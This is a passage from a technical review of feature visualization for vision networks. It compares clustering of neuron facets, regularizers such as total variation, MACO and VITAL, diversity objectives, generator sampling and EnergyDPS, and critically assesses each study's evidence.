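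Other researchers who counted classes found the same pattern as Sadeghi. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports no class-selective neurons in shallow layers. In the third convolutional layer, 5% of neurons were quite selective, and most selective neurons were in deeper layers. One would expect this of a network whose last layer classifies the image.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) examined channels in ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. They collected the 50 patches that activate each channel most and multiplied three scores, which measure how clearly the patches form clusters, how well the clusters match ImageNet classes, and how distinctly each cluster can be named in words. Channels in the last block of layers scored much higher than those in the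 block before it, a difference in the same direction as in the 2016 paper.

This support is modest because they compared only two blocks. Their check on the first score is also flawed. To see what clusters would look like by chance, they rotated all the patches' vectors together, but this keeps every distance between them the same and so cannot remove any clusters. The difference must therefore come mainly from the other two scores. The index would also miss the facets of a "bell pepper" neuron whose top patches all came from one class, because clusters within a single class cannot match different classes.

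### How many facets there are

The number of images per neuron depends on k, the number of clusters, which Nguyen and colleagues set to ten for every neuron. K-means always returns k clusters, so it splits a class with three kinds of photograph into ten groups and merges some kinds in a class with thirty. When the paper shows one image per class, it uses the largest cluster, but Nguyen and colleagues admit that this cluster may be large only because it holds leftover photographs that k-means could not separate. They note that k can be changed, and call finding the true number of facets automatically an important open question.

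Clustering on the flat map adds to the uncertainty. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give an example with 100 points in 100 dimensions, which t-SNE draws as two clearly separate groups. They measure the separation by the silhouette score. For each point, this compares the average distance a to the other members of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

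s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points is close to 1 when clusters are tight and well separated, and about 0 when there are no clusters. It was 0.918 on the map and 0.006 in the original data.

They prove that this can happen with any dataset. In the formula for the shares, adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ²ᵢ), which cancels. The shares stay the same, and so do the possible maps. But if C is large, all the points are almost equally far apart, so the same map can come from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues had shown a simpler case: 500 random points appeared to form clumps at a low perplexity. They also warn that the size of a cluster on the map, and its distance from other clusters, may mean nothing.

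t-SNE is more reliable at preserving real clusters than at avoiding false ones. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs that sufficiently well-separated clusters remain separate on the map, although they also cite real datasets whose clusters it failed to show. For bell peppers, the main danger is that t-SNE splits photographs that vary gradually, for instance in camera distance, into clusters that look like separate types.

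This distortion makes the number of clusters on the map poor evidence for the number of facets, but it does less damage to the individual images. A starting image needs 15 photographs that resemble one another, and t-SNE is designed to keep similar photographs together. If it splits one type into two clusters, the result will probably be two similar images, which a reader can recognize as duplicates. Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE tends to absorb distant outliers into the nearest groups, so a stray photograph could enter an average, but it would make up only a fifteenth of it. Running k-means on the 50-number vectors would avoid the map's distortion, though someone would still have to choose k.

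Methods from 2026 determine the number of clusters from the data. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops each photograph to the patch that excites the neuron most, groups the patches, and keeps the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. The score needs at least two clusters, so on its own it can't show that a neuron has only one facet. *DUNE* uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves ambiguous points out of every cluster. It groups strongly activating inputs by how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the chosen neuron's activation. Two photographs that look different can therefore fall into one cluster if they excite the neuron through the same previous-layer neurons. In the 2016 method, the chosen neuron's weights had no influence on the grouping.

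## Regularizers and what they do to the image

The searches that produced the ten pepper images used two regularizers to keep out noise. A regularizer can also affect which facets an image shows. The pepper images differ mostly in colour, number and background, and most regularizers influence at least one of these.

### Five hand-made regularizers

The α-norm is the simplest. It penalizes large pixel values:

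R(x) = λ Σᵢ |xᵢ|^α

With α = 2, the version that Simonyan and colleagues used, each step also pulls every pixel value towards zero (usually a neutral grey) by an amount proportional to the value. A higher α mainly affects extreme values. The penalty prevents glaring colours, but it treats each pixel separately, so a smooth surface and noise made of the same values get the same penalty. Nguyen and colleagues add that the penalty doesn't make the overall distribution of colours more realistic.

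Gaussian blur, which Yosinski and colleagues used, replaces each pixel after a gradient step with a weighted average of its surroundings. Noise largely cancels out because it alternates between neighbouring pixels, but edges also soften. An image can be treated as a sum of waves, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. *Feature Visualization* explains that blurring amounts to a penalty that grows with a wave's frequency. Blurring therefore suppresses the fine waves that noise mostly consists of, but sharp edges need those waves too.

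Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σ √[(x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))²]

Here i and j are a pixel's row and column, and the sum runs over all pixels and colour channels. If a row of pixels goes from 0 to 1, it adds 1 to the total variation whether the change happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. A penalty on squared differences would be 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps, so it would favour a smeared edge. Noise makes both penalties large because the values keep going up and down. Penalizing total variation therefore removes noise and keeps edges, but it leaves unnatural colours and repeated fragments of objects.

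Jitter changes which part of the image each step updates. The search works on a canvas of, say, 272 by 272 pixels. Each step passes a randomly placed window of 227 by 227 pixels through the network and changes only the pixels in that window. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters tends to lose its effect when the window moves, whereas an object still excites the neuron. The resulting images are crisp, but jitter doesn't improve the colours or reduce the repeated fragments.

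Wei and colleagues shuffled the red, green and blue channels of a photograph and used the results as starting points in a search for images with the same activations as the original at the end of the convolutional layers. They obtained six images in pop-art colours, all with activations within 1% of the photograph's. The activations depend only weakly on broad areas of colour, so the gradient does little to correct the colours. This may also be why searches that start from average photographs tend to keep their starting colours.

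The remedy was the patch prior, the third term in this regularizer:

R(x) = Rα‖x‖² + Rβ‖∇x‖² + Rγ Σₚ ‖x̃ₚ − d̃ₚ‖²

Rα, Rβ and Rγ are weights. The first two terms limit the pixel values and the differences between neighbouring pixels. For the third, the program divides the image into overlapping patches xₚ, finds the most similar patch dₚ for each one in a database of photographs, and penalizes the distance between the two. The tildes mean that it first adjusts for each image's mean and spread. The program alternates between finding matches and changing the image.

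Wei and colleagues tested the patch prior by reconstructing 100 photographs from their activations. The average error relative to the original was 0.32 with the patch prior, 0.51 without it, and 0.45 when the search had no patch prior but started from matching patches. Nguyen and colleagues found that colours were substantially better in reconstructions, but the class images still contained repeated fragments and lacked detail.

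For class neurons, the patches came from photographs of the same class. An image for "orange" could therefore turn orange because of the database, even if the neuron did not respond to colour.

### Centre-biased regularization

None of these regularizers prevents the same object from appearing several times in the image. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a gradient step for "ostrich" both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and adds fragments of new ones, and the two effects can't be separated. But they had noticed that very strong smoothing often produces a single blurry object in the middle. Centre-biased regularization starts with such a blur and then sharpens it, mostly at the centre.

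Each iteration has two steps. The first changes the image to raise the neuron's activation, and the second looks for a similar image with less total variation. A parameter λ sets how close the smoothed image must stay to the unsmoothed one, so a low λ means strong smoothing. The first three of the five phases run for 150 iterations each:

| Phase | Canvas (pixels) | λ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
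| 1 | 227 × 227 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 2 | 272 × 272 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 3 | 327 × 327 | 2 | 1 |

The learning rate is the size of the activation step. Its fall from 11 to 1 is meant to keep the search on the object from phase 1 and leave little opportunity for new ones to form. The canvas grows because the program enlarges the image by 20% between phases. The network takes in only 227 by 227 pixels, so the program places a window of that size at random, keeping its centre within a small square in the middle of the canvas. Every window therefore includes the middle pixels, but few or none include the outermost ones.

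Phases 4 and 5 only sharpen the image. The program crops the gradient to the central 127 by 127 pixels of the window, leaving the rest of the window unchanged. Phase 4 runs for 30 iterations and works only on the middle of the image. Phase 5 runs for 10 more and lets the window move anywhere on the canvas, which evens out the sharpness between centre and edges.

The method makes a single object more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Its bias towards one central object suits ImageNet, where most photographs look like that, but it works against facets that show several objects, such as the group of red peppers, however strongly the neuron responds to them.

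### The 2016 comparison

Nguyen and colleagues compared the regularizers by placing images of the same classes side by side. To be fair to the older methods, they used the classes for which earlier papers had published images. In their view, total variation alone did as well as total variation with jitter, and both did better than the α-norm, blur or the patch prior. Blur did equally well when they combined it with jitter and reduced its radius during the search.

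Centre bias produced far fewer repeated fragments, but from a random start the milk can appeared without any background. Starting from an average of photographs gave the most natural colours and backgrounds that differed between classes, though some repetition remained. Adding centre bias to this second method did not substantially improve the images, perhaps because the average already shows where the object should be.

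All of this rests on the authors' own impressions. They call it "a subjective judgement" and invite readers to decide for themselves. They also don't show some of the preliminary experiments. The differences in repetition and colour are visible at a glance, but a claim that two methods are equally good needs stronger evidence.

### From weak to strong priors

*Feature Visualization* orders these methods from weakest to strongest regularization. A search with no regularizer is at the weak end and produces noise. Penalties on fine detail come next, followed by random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Learned priors, such as a second network trained to generate realistic images, are stronger still. At the strong end, the search only picks out real photographs.

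A stronger prior gives a clearer image but makes it harder to tell which parts of it came from the neuron. If a weakly regularized image for "milk can" shows a table, the table probably raises the activation. With a strong prior, the table might be there only because cans usually stand on tables.

The Fourier parameterization, which *Feature Visualization* recommends, is a way to reduce noise without forbidding it. Instead of pixels, the search adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image. Each wave's coefficient c is the product of a fixed weight w, which is larger for broad waves, and a number z that the search can change. In plain gradient ascent, a step of size ε then changes the coefficient by

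Δc = ε · w² · ∂a/∂c

If w halves whenever the frequency doubles, as it roughly does in natural images, a wave twice as fine grows a quarter as fast. The article treats colours similarly, so the search moves faster along colour combinations that are common in photographs. It also applies random shifts, rotations of up to five degrees and scaling by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

It isn't clear whether this parameterization counts as a regularizer. Fine waves can still form if the gradient consistently pushes toward them, so it may only delay them. *Feature Visualization* reports that the images keep changing if the search runs much longer, which is consistent with a delay. But the parameterization seems to reduce noise when every other regularizer is off.

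### MACO: fixed magnitudes

The Fourier parameterization works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) to make class images for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. On average, these images had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. This didn't happen with older networks such as VGG.

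Their method, MACO, therefore fixes the strength of every wave. A wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs, and the search can change only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))]

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random crop with added noise, and E is the average over such crops. Fel and colleagues kept the magnitudes fixed because people recognize objects mainly by phase. The method needs no penalty weight λ, and the search has half as many numbers to adjust.

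"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" reports scores for 500 class images for each of three networks. One score was the distance from an image to photographs of its class, measured in the network's own activations. For the vision transformer, this was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the Fourier parameterization. The FID, a measure of how far a set of images differs statistically from real photographs, differed less, at 242 with MACO and 258 with the Fourier parameterization. Six other classifiers recognized the MACO images with 48% to 97% accuracy and the Fourier images with 20% to 64% accuracy.

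In another experiment, Fel and colleagues found that the more natural images excited the class neurons less. Removing the random crops and the noise from MACO raised the images' average class score from 5.05 to 11.7, but their distance from real photographs also grew, from 618 to 707.

A high activation alone doesn't make an image a good example. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts brain activity. The images for a face-selective brain area produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent interpret these images as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical faces.

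Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image may not explain the network well, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image with unnatural magnitudes. A neuron that responds to a fine mesh, for instance, may need stronger fine waves than the average photograph contains. Magnitudes also differ between natural images, such as a close-up of fur and a view of open sky, but MACO would give both the same magnitudes.

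### VITAL: matching the statistics of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. For a class neuron, the references are 50 random photographs of the class, and for a hidden neuron, they are the 50 photograph patches that activate it most.

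For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest and compares them with the sorted activations of the references:

loss = (1/n) Σₖ (zₖ − rₖ)²

Here n is the number of positions, zₖ is the k-th lowest activation in the new image, and rₖ is the average of the k-th lowest across the references. Because the activations are sorted, the loss doesn't depend on where they occur. If a channel responds to eyes and is strongly active at two positions in a typical dog photograph, an image covered in eyes would have too many high values and so a large loss. The total loss also includes small penalties on total variation and on pixel values.

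Görgün and colleagues scored the methods using images for every ImageNet class. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, the classifier they visualized, and for CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text. DeepInversion, an older method, maximizes the class score and also uses feature statistics.

| Images | Correct class, ResNet-50 | Correct class, CLIP | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
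|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

The CLIP column is the most informative, since VITAL's search uses ResNet-50's activations but not CLIP's. MACO's low scores depend partly on the settings. The 29.4% accuracy is for images of 224 by 224 pixels, and it fell to 2.1% at 1,024 by 1,024. Fel and colleagues used 512 by 512 pixels and a different version of ResNet, and found that other classifiers recognized at least 82% of the MACO images made for that version.

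For 90 hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues compared images made by MACO, Fourier and VITAL with the 50 photographs that excite each neuron most. A MACO image had about a 26% chance of exciting its neuron more than a photograph from this set did, a Fourier image 31%, and a VITAL image 56%. This is surprising because MACO and Fourier maximize activation and VITAL doesn't. VITAL may score higher partly because it copies the statistics of patches that already excite the neuron strongly.

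The results for class neurons are harder to interpret because the class neuron isn't part of the loss and, as in the 2016 method, doesn't affect which photographs are chosen. If many of the photographs show stuffed peppers, VITAL's images will tend to include stuffing whether or not the "bell pepper" neuron responds to it.

When Görgün and colleagues visualize a hidden neuron, they multiply each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to that neuron. When they did the same for "agaric", a class of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and its colour. Without the relevance scores, it showed a whole mushroom, stem included. They describe this as a trade-off between an image people can understand and one faithful to the network's decision process.

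Mixing 20 photographs from outside the class into the references lowered the share of images that CLIP recognized from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the images correctly. An image can thus contain a good deal of unrelated material without affecting the visualized network's accuracy.

### Facets under MACO and VITAL

Neither method separates facets by itself. MACO makes one image per target, and nothing in its objective favours a single facet over a mixture. Fel and colleagues obtain several images per class, but only by changing the target. They use CRAFT to split a class's activations into several directions, then make an image for each direction. CRAFT uses the same factorization that Wei and colleagues used for styles. The directions need not be facets. For "rabbit", Görgün and colleagues list the top five as face, ear, fur, grass and surface, most of which could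 appear in the same photograph.

VITAL can show separate facets if the user first sorts its reference images into groups. Görgün and colleagues divided the photographs of each of three classes into ten clusters and made one image per cluster from the 50 photographs nearest its centre. On a t-SNE map, the images were spread over the different kinds of photograph, as expected, because each image copies the statistics of its own cluster. They also split the patches that excite a hidden channel. For one channel, this produced separate images of an abacus and a bell pepper, where MACO had given only one image.

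VITAL, like the 2016 method, separates the feature types by clustering. Its images are clearer, but its reference photographs influence the whole search, whereas the 2016 method uses an average photograph only as the starting point.

### What researchers use now

Researchers still use the hand-made regularizers, often on features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combines a squared α-norm and total variation with random shifts, scaling and rotation. For a "golf ball" feature, this produces round shapes with the texture of a golf ball. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies much the same set to image generators. It optimizes the generator's compressed version of an image, which still has a two-dimensional layout, so total variation works on it too. Two further penalties keep the values within the range that the generator can turn back into a picture.

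*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MACO as probably the latest addition to feature visualization, and adapts it to make images that give a classifier's last layer no information. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use MACO to visualize the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction, then check whether the network's response to the visualization preserves that prediction. For ResNet-50, top-1 accuracy was 92% with neurons and 83% with features from a sparse autoencoder. For a vision transformer, it was 11% with neurons and 99% with the features. The regularizer was the same each time, so it isn't necessarily the cause of a poor image.

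*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints, including those of MACO and VITAL, may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes a replacement called EnergyDPS. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) introduces one such bias deliberately. It uses the Fourier parameterization on images of patients' nerve cells and adds a penalty on absolute pixel values to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in one of its images does not show that the feature responds to darkness.

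## Optimizing or sampling several different images of one neuron

Sorting photographs first is one way to obtain several images of a neuron. Other methods skip that step and produce variety during the search, either by rewarding images for differing from one another or by drawing many images from a model of what photographs look like. Each method succeeds only if its images differ in things the neuron responds to, and it is easy to produce images that differ in other ways. For example, two images of the same pepper differ if one has a strip of blue sky in a corner, even if the neuron ignores the sky.

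### A reward for being different

The method in *Feature Visualization* optimizes several images of a neuron at once and adds a diversity term to the objective, which grows as the images become less alike. It compares images by texture, using a measure from programs that repaint a photograph in an artist's style. For each image, it takes the activations a of one layer and calculates how strongly every pair of channels i and j is active in the same places:

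G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p)

The sum runs over all positions p, and the results for all pairs form the image's Gram matrix. The diversity term treats each Gram matrix as a list of numbers and compares the lists of every two images m and n:

C = − Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ (Gₘ · Gₙ) / (‖Gₘ‖ ‖Gₙ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. The search then maximizes the activations and C together.

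Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for curves. Image A has fur activations of 2 and 1 and curve activations of 0 and 1. Its Gram matrix contains 2² + 1² = 5 for fur with fur, 0² + 1² = 1 for curves with curves, and 2·0 + 1·1 = 1 for fur with curves, which appears twice. The table compares A with three second images.

| Second image | Fur | Curves | Gram matrix as a list | Cosine with A |
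|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with its two positions swapped | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Mostly curves | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0.43 |
| A with extra curves | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | 5, 3, 3, 9 | 0.68 |

C counts each pair twice, so it is −2 for the first pair, −0.86 for the second and −1.36 for the third. Moving the content around does not raise C. Replacing most of the fur with curves raises it the most, but the search will do this only if the neuron responds to curves nearly as strongly as to fur, or if C has a large weight. The third image shows the method's weakness. If the neuron responds only to fur, the extra curves leave its activation unchanged but still increase the search objective by raising C.

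The article's examples come from GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. An ordinary optimized image for channel 143 of layer mixed4a shows eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, so the channel seems to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that strongly activate the channel are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur.

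This case is convincing because the diverse images left something out. If an image without eyes still excites the channel, the channel doesn't need eyes, regardless of why the image differs from the others. Inferring that the channel responds to a feature because one image contains it is riskier. *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing the images to differ can produce unrelated artifacts, and gives eyes as the example. Both conclusions depend on how strongly each image excites the channel, which the article doesn't report.

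For channel 9 of mixed5a, the images show several kinds of ball. A second fault, according to the article, is that the images may differ in unnatural ways. Ideally, one image would show footballs and another golf or tennis balls, but the term only rewards different textures, so a single image can still mix several kinds. Methods based on photographs, such as that of Wei and colleagues, can split facets more naturally, also according to the article.

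Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Someone who saw only the cats would not predict the cars, which is a good argument for generating diverse images. But the diversity term can also introduce unrelated objects, so one would want to confirm the cars with photographs. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, which shows the channels of nine GoogLeNet layers, recommends looking at both diverse images and photographs from mixed4d onwards, where channels that react to several unrelated concepts first appear. In the last of the nine layers, most of the images are nonsensical collages.

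### How much an image can change

Cadena and colleagues turned the diversity term into a measurement. Since separate searches had mostly shown only one of the stripe positions that excite their model complex cell, they optimized six images together, with this objective:

L = Σ aᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation for image xᵢ, and P(xᵢ) is the probability that a separate network, trained on small photographs, assigns to xᵢ. The distance d between two images is the difference between the activations they produce in the preceding layer. The last term depends only on the two most similar images.

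They used the smallest distance between any two images because the average can be high even when the images bunch together. For example, the distance between two patches of stripes can be measured as an angle, with 180 degrees for opposite positions of the bands. The average distance among six patches is 108 degrees whether three are at one position and three at the opposite one, or all six are evenly spaced. The smallest distance is 0 degrees in the first case and 60 degrees in the second.

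The weight λ determines how much activation the search gives up for variety. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one that held the average activation above a threshold. The threshold was 80% of the maximum for the model cell, for which the method produced evenly spaced stripes, and 90% for classifiers. They also gave every image the same overall contrast. This makes irrelevant differences reduce activation more, because contrast used for a pattern that the neuron ignores can't be used for one that excites it.

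In one early layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold and up to 100-fold, while reducing the activation by no more than 10%. In a copy of the network with random weights, the images could not differ nearly as much. This control shows that the method can't produce the same variety in every network, and that the neurons' tolerance for different images comes mostly from training.

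The images suggested two kinds of tolerance. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Another responded to circular shapes of many sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its patch. The team tested for the first kind by optimizing one large image so that any window cut from it would excite the neuron. They tested for the second by averaging pairs of the six images pixel by pixel and checking whether the averages still excited the neuron. Neurons that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

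In ResNet-50's early layers, by contrast, the images differed less at the same 90% threshold, and almost no neurons had windows from the large image that looked like the six optimized images. Averages of pairs still worked well. The two classifiers have comparable accuracy on ImageNet, and one image per neuron would not have revealed this difference.

Much of this variety is real but doesn't reflect separate facets. The position of a stripe can change gradually, so six patches of stripes are six samples from a continuous range, and the method doesn't distinguish such a range from six separate types of input. The threshold also applies to the average over the images, not to each image. If five of them reach 100% of the maximum, the sixth can fall to 40% without bringing the average below 90%, and it would then be poor evidence of what activates the neuron.

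### Diverse images shown to mice

A researcher can read off how strongly an image activates a neuron in an artificial network, but has to measure the response in an animal. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and overnight trained networks to predict each neuron's response. They used these networks to find one best image for a neuron and 20 others that differed as much as possible, each with a predicted response at least 85% as strong as the best image's. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice to measure the actual responses.

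Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the diverse images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than predicted. The team had mostly selected neurons whose images were especially varied, but a further test with randomly chosen neurons gave a similar result.

For comparison, they changed the best image in random directions, keeping each result closer to the original than any of the 20 diverse images was. These altered images produced 55% of the response that the diverse images did, and patches of real photographs that were similarly close to the best image produced 63%. The diverse images differed more from the best image yet excited the neurons more, so their differences were not arbitrary. The same comparison would be easy to run in an artificial network and would be a useful addition to any set of diverse images.

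For many of the neurons, one part of the image was unexpectedly the same in all 20 versions, while the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues built new images with this structure, which produced 86% of the response to the original diverse images. Images with the texture everywhere produced only 31%. Removing the fixed part from the best image reduced the response to 74%, and removing the textured part reduced it to 33%. Such a neuron thus responds best to two different patterns side by side, much like the both-colours neuron in the toy example, so an image that combines them represents it correctly.

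Photographs alone would have been a poor basis for this work. The team used the trained networks to predict responses to 41 million patches of photographs, and only 0.006% of the predicted responses reached the 85% level. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches, so a method that starts by clustering photographs would have had few patches to cluster for most neurons. The patches also varied less than the synthesized images, though they looked similar.

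### Sampling from a generator network

Neurons in higher layers respond to whole objects and scenes, which are much harder to draw than stripes. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, left the drawing to a second network. Their generator G takes a code h of 4,096 numbers and turns it into an image. It learned to do this by reconstructing photographs from their layer-six activations. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

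h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

The penalty weight λ is 0.005, and the program keeps each number in the code within a range based on the values it takes for photographs. The generator can therefore draw every image in the search.

With a prior this strong, the generator could be responsible for most of what the image shows. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for one classifier, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. The generator was the same each time, yet the images for the altered classes came out in pieces, in the wrong colours or blurred. The neuron can therefore override the generator's prior, at least when the features it responds to are this unusual.

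Another experiment linked odd-looking images to the variety within a class. The image for "school bus" showed a bus at the edge of the frame, and only 2% of the training photographs showed a bus in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved those photographs into their own class, did the same for four other classes, and retrained the classifier. The image for the new class's neuron showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, so the method can produce a standard view if the neuron has learned one. They concluded that neurons with less orderly images had learned from varied photographs, and that visualizing such neurons requires methods that show each type separately.

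They also found some variety by accident, while making art. They maximized two class neurons at once, with a penalty for any difference between the two activations. "American lobster" with "candle" produced a scene of people eating a lobster from a plate, and "prison" with "candle" produced a prison seen from outside at night. They regard these as new facets, which is plausible, but the second neuron caused the difference, so the images could also be compromises that activate neither neuron strongly. Comparing the lobster neuron's activation for the dinner scene with its activation for an ordinary lobster would help to settle this.

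Without such tricks, the generator method gave nearly the same picture from every start. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, this was a close-up of a plant against green. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore replaced the search for one best code with a walk through many good ones. They wanted images x that are likely given the class c, and this probability is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x), the probability of the image itself times the classifier's confidence in the class. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each part contributes one term to the step:

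h ← h + ε₁ (R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(c|G(h))/∂h + noise

To compute R(h), the program generates the image from the code h and uses the classifier's layer six to turn that image back into a code. The first term moves h towards R(h), which keeps the images realistic. The second term makes the classifier more confident, and the third is meant to encourage variety.

The version that produced the best images used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and noise of size 10⁻¹⁷. More noise made the images worse. Most of the movement seems to come from the first term, because without it the walk stayed at one image. The procedure is therefore only loosely random sampling, and one can't infer a facet's importance from the number of images that show it.

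For "volcano", Nguyen and colleagues ran ten walks of 200 steps, discarded images that the classifier gave a probability below 0.97, and displayed 400 of the rest, chosen at random. The volcanoes include dormant and glowing ones, under skies ranging from midday blue to black. The "pool table" images show green, blue or red felt. They used the same method on a face-detecting neuron in layer five and got human faces from several angles, masks, dogs' faces, and houses with windows like eye sockets.

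The update rule does not reward an image for differing from earlier ones, so the houses did not appear because the method forced the images to differ. They also had to pass the 0.97 filter, which for a hidden neuron compares its activation with those of the other channels at the same position. The houses therefore look like a real facet, though this should be confirmed with photographs of houses. The volcano's sky is a weaker case because skies vary in photographs of volcanoes, so they will vary in the samples even if they don't affect the neuron's activation.

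The samples can also miss facets. The average similarity score between images of the same class was 0.23 for the samples and 0.10 for real photographs, so the samples were less varied than the photographs that the class neuron has to recognize.

### A distribution of images

How much variety should a set of images have? *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes an answer that does not involve a diversity term. It describes a feature by a whole distribution q of images, which should stay as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images while reaching a chosen average activation m:

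minimize KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

Here s(x) is the activation for image x, and E_q is the average over images drawn from q. The KL divergence measures how far q departs from p, and is zero if the two are the same. The solution has a simple form:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

The number β increases with m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every natural image keeps some probability, but probability shifts toward the images that activate the feature more strongly.

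To see how this affects facets, suppose that 8% of all photographs show rows of produce and give a neuron an activation of 2, 2% show shop fronts and give it an activation of 3, and the other 90% do not activate it.

| β | Produce | Shop fronts | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | under 1% |

At β = 1, a few samples would probably include both facets. At β = 3, shop fronts displace the produce, and as β grows further, only the most activating image remains. The paper describes activation maximization as this limiting case, with the regularizer in place of p. Because β affects which facets appear, it would make sense to draw samples at several values.

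Selecting photographs above a fixed activation also has drawbacks, according to the paper. Most of the selected photographs may lie barely over the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change much of the selection. In a two-dimensional test where both approaches had the same average activation, the thresholded distribution was further from the original than the smoothly weighted one. This follows from the definition of the smoothly weighted distribution as the closest one to the original with that average.

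The paper draws the samples with a method called EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. At every step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, calculates how to raise the feature's activation for that estimate, and shifts the image accordingly. Each run starts from new noise, so the images differ even though the method doesn't reward them for being different.

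The main experiment compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. It used features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of the vision network DINOv3. For 100 features, the three methods reached similar activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. EnergyDPS did best on one automatic measure of image quality, scoring 0.58 against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second measure, it was level with DiffExplainer and ahead of MACO.

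Four people then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, described what each set had in common, and rated how clear this was from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Two AI models did the same task and also rated EnergyDPS highest.

These ratings are good evidence that the images are clear, but not that they cover a feature's facets. The raters were looking for one shared meaning, so they might have given a low rating to a set with two shop fronts and two rows of fruit, even if the feature responds to both. Four images are also too few to find uncommon facets. If a facet makes up 10% of the distribution, about two thirds of sets of four will miss it.

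EnergyDPS does not force its images to differ, but its samples follow the frequencies of natural images. If two facets activate a feature equally, the one that is rarer in photographs will also be rarer in the samples. According to the paper, a preference for natural images can also hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Drawing more samples would help with rare facets, but EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than methods that optimize an image directly.

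## Choosing the facet in advance in CLIP's neurons

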